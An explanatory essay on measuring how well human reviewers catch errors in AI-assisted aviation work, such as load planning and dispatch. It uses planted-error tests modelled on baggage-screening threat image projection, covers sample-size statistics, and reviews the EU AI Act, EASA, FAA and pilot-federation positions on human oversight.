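A company can give its reviewers a good procedure and regular practice and still not know how many errors they catch. It can't find out from approval rates. If 1 load sheet in 5,000 has a serious error, a batch of 2,000 has a 67% chance of containing none, so a controller who reads every sheet and one who reads nothing could both correctly approve the whole batch.

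Override rates alone don't show whether the human check works, because a rise can mean that reviewers are catching more errors or that they are rejecting more good recommendations. The number of errors caught doesn't help much either without the total number of errors. Catching 12 in a year would be excellent if there were 13 but alarming if there were 60.

A very short time on screen can show that a check did not happen, since nobody can compare two documents in two seconds, but a longer time doesn't show that the check worked. In the life-support experiment, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

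Testing the human check on real errors alone takes too long. A planner who approves 20,000 sheets a year meets about four serious errors, and the company learns of the missed ones only if someone else notices them. If the company plants errors, it knows how many there are and can count how many the reviewers catch.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Many airports routinely plant errors. A system called *threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings. The system records whether the screener spots it, then gives feedback. The test brings nothing dangerous into the airport because it changes only the image.

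Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

Airports use the fake threats to improve detection as well as to measure it. The fakes make threats appear more often, which counters screeners' tendency to miss rare targets. They also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats seldom provide. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest this feedback could improve detection, but they did not test this.

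Researchers working at a European airport found a hit rate of 88%, and they cite other studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. The trained professionals at the airport knew that the system was in use but still missed about one fake in eight.

The rate for real threats could be worse, because some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% for threats added to a bag.

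The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That is a good reason to use it to keep screeners alert, but a weaker reason to use the hit rate to measure their performance. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones ((0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66). Among the images of bags, the fakes also tended to look more realistic when the threat was harder to see, so the unrealistic ones were probably easier to find even apart from looking fake.

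A hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. And it comes from screeners who regularly see fake threats, so it might change if an airport stopped showing them.

### Keeping planted errors out of operation

Threat image projection is safe because the fake exists only on the screen. A freight or airline office can follow the same principle by altering a copy and leaving the working document alone:

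| Job | What to plant | What to leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Load planning | A copy of a load sheet with a group of passengers missing | The sheet that goes to the crew |
| Routing | A copy of a flight plan that carries too little fuel or crosses airspace that has just closed | The plan that goes to the crew and air traffic control |
| Maintenance | An image of a known defect from another engine, among images that the software passed | The aircraft's own parts and records |

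Route errors planted to test dispatchers need to be clearly wrong. Experienced dispatchers can disagree about a route that passes near a storm, so such cases belong in a training discussion. In maintenance, nobody should test a colleague by putting a defective part into the stores.

Several safeguards can keep the altered copy from reaching an aircraft:

1. **Block it automatically.** Each copy carries a hidden marker, and the software that sends load sheets, files flight plans or opens work orders rejects anything with that marker. Before the first test, staff try to send some harmless marked copies to make sure the block works.
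2. **Reveal it at once.** As soon as the reviewer chooses "release" or "hold", the screen shows that this was a test. The reveal has to come before anyone phones the gate or stops the loading.
3. **Review the real document afresh.** The reviewer then gets the real version and the full time to check it. If they reported a different error from the planted one, the office treats it as real, because the original may contain a mistake of its own.
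4. **Account for every copy.** Someone outside the desk records when each planted error went in and came out. If one is missing, the flight or aircraft concerned waits until they find it.
5. **Stop after an escape.** If a planted error gets past the block, the tests end until the company has found out why.
6. **Keep the test data separate.** Planted errors must not enter maintenance histories or the data from which software learns.

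Suppose 12 planners each receive two planted errors a month, or 288 a year in total. If the automatic block fails once in 10,000 times, a planted error would get past it about once every 35 years. The same planners face about 48 real serious errors a year, and if they missed 20%, about 10 would get through. Planting errors would therefore prevent more harm than it risked if it improved their checking even slightly.

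Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. They also have to treat every error as real until the screen shows that it was a test. Otherwise, a planner might suspect that a real problem is a test and ignore it.

Live tests are least suitable on a disrupted day, when nobody has time to review a document twice. The company can instead replay past disrupted days in separate sessions, although people may check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. An office without the software to block marked copies should run all its tests in such sessions.

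### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted errors in a test. That sounds conclusive, but reviewers who normally missed 10% of such errors would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score (0.9³⁰). At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the true miss rate is below about 10%. After a perfect score, a quick estimate is

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of planted errors.

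Supporting a claim that reviewers miss less than 1% takes 299 planted errors with no misses. If the reviewers miss one or two, the test has to be larger:

| Claim to support, at 95% confidence | Planted errors if they miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miss less than 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| They miss less than 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| They miss less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

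The company has to choose the number of planted errors in advance. If it keeps adding more until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

The 12 planners would need just over a year to check 299 planted errors. Each would see only about 25 of them, so even a perfect result would describe the desk as a whole rather than any one planner. A planner who caught all 25 could still be missing 11% of errors overall. The calculation also assumes that each error is a separate test. If 200 of them are versions of the same missing minus sign, the results mostly measure whether planners notice that one mistake.

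Baggage screeners miss about 12% of fake threats, so few desks should expect to prove a miss rate below 1%. Measuring the catch rate and watching for changes is more realistic. If reviewers catch 240 of 300 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 75% and 84%. Reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it.

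### Easy errors and flattering scores

A large test can still overstate how many errors people catch if the planted errors are too easy. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Suppose load planners had the same catch rates, and nine in ten planted errors were typing mistakes. They would catch about 77% of the planted errors (0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 31). If half the real errors were of the harder kind, they would catch only about 57% of the real errors. The test would overstate their catch rate, and planting more errors in the same mix would not correct that.

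The company should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type of error. It can take examples of each type from incidents and near misses, especially those that got past a reviewer. The test will still leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered yet.

A planted error should count as caught only if the reviewer holds back the document, because at both Birmingham and Canberra someone noticed a problem and the aircraft still left with the wrong load sheet. Testers must also record how often reviewers hold back unaltered documents, since a reviewer who held back everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

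### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. For AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

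Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them in July 2026 by amending the Act. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, it moved to 2 August 2028.

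Article 14 applies to civil aviation only indirectly. When the European Commission writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". That duty already covered parts of the EU's civil aviation regulation, and the July amendment extended it to seven more articles. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amended text, calls the amendment a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities in charge.

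An airline therefore can't work out its duties from Article 14 alone. It has to wait for the aviation rules, and the amendment has no list of systems to settle whether load-planning or dispatch software counts as a safety component. Ordinary parcel-routing software doesn't obviously belong to any of the stand-alone high-risk categories, although software that also assigns work to drivers based on their behaviour might.

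### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants people to have a clear and workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from failures. It suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA slides on ICAO's website also list the risk of de-skilling as a point to assess.

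A company could answer the question about a realistic role much better with the results of a planted-error test than with a description of its procedure. The results also matter if the company relies on EASA's view that a tool may need no formal qualification when someone fully and independently verifies its output, because it is then making a claim about how many errors its reviewers catch. If they miss a fifth of the planted errors, it would be hard to call their review full verification.

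### The US position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, treats problems between people and automation as human-factors issues, not AI issues, unless AI adds risks that other automation doesn't have. The roadmap mainly concerns AI in aircraft and related systems used in flight, so it offers little guidance on load planning or dispatch.

A good argument for this approach is that people became complacent about automation long before modern AI, and regulators already have methods for evaluating how crews use it. But the exception could cover a lot, including the inconsistent answers of language-model assistants, which people used to fixed-rule software may not expect.

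The FAA also uses AI itself. Its SMART platform, which helps plan more efficient flight paths, is active at all 22 centres that control en-route traffic, but some lawmakers have asked for a pause (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). In October, Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* that they wanted Congress's auditor to review how the agency had assessed the risks.

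Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that AI will give controllers information and will be introduced gradually (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). Leaving decisions to controllers makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a poor suggestion.

### The pilots' federations

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 joint position by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), warns that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. It calls for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do, and for professionals to challenge the system's outputs when necessary.

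The federations say that an AI system should offer pilots options, never a single fixed outcome, and should show how it selected those options and its level of confidence in them. They also say pilots must be able to override any automation that depends on the system. The federations argue that people who remain accountable for a decision need a matching degree of control.

These features may help people catch errors, but they don't guarantee it. In the experiments described earlier, showing people two answers or a confidence figure often failed to improve their decisions, and an override button is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem. A planted-error test could measure how often pilots reject bad options and accept good ones, which would show whether their trust is calibrated.

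In the paper, ECA and IFALPA say companies should use data about professionals' work only with the professionals' collective consent, and they oppose using flight-monitoring data to punish people. Results from tests with planted errors are just as sensitive, so a company should agree with its staff beforehand who will see individual scores and what will happen after a low score.

None of these four texts sets a minimum catch rate:

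| | What it asks for | Weak evidence someone might offer | What planted errors would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the user manual | How many wrong outputs they catch |
| EASA | A clear and workable human role | A written procedure | Whether people can carry it out on an ordinary day and a disrupted one |
| FAA | Existing human-factors methods, unless AI adds new risks | An evaluation of older automation | Whether people miss more of the AI system's errors |
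| ECA and IFALPA | Options, reasons, confidence levels and an override | A screen with all four | Whether people use them to reject bad options and keep good ones |

### Can people do what these rules expect?

Some critics think people cannot do all that duties of human oversight require. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament noted that using a human in the loop to correct AI "is not feasible in all cases". ICAO describes monitoring automation as something people are "not particularly good at doing", and Bainbridge made much the same argument in 1983.

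Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as requiring only a warning. The training experiments suggest that a warning alone would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law requires effective oversight, so providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

They also point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many flights each person handles and how much training they get. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the employer's duties to include it too.

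Enforcement is also difficult, because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and re-creating the conditions afterwards to test people would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the instructions that reviewers received or the time they spent on each decision. A company that had been planting errors to test its reviewers could show those experts what share the reviewers caught before the incident.

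Testing a human check with planted errors requires a known right answer, which some decisions lack. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of AI that selects job candidates, where the provider, the employer and a court may all disagree about whether the result was fair. An error is easier to establish when a load sheet leaves out 51 passengers, because somebody can count them. Planted errors can therefore provide stronger evidence about checks of load sheets than about checks of routes near a storm.

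A rule that mentions only over-reliance could encourage people to reject too many recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design their systems to make overseers overcorrect, which could cost deployers money and harm the people affected by the decisions. Counting needless holds as well as missed errors would reveal overcorrection.

Appointing an overseer proves very little, as critics say. But hit rates of 80 to 90% in baggage screening suggest that people can catch most errors of a given kind if they practise on them and get feedback. A company can reasonably promise only what its own results support. If its safety assessment is based on reviewers catching 95% of serious errors, but they catch only 60% in a realistic test, eight times as many will get through as it planned for. The company should correct the assessment and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same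 people noticing the error, such as a compulsory headcount or a fixed rule that rejects impossible values.
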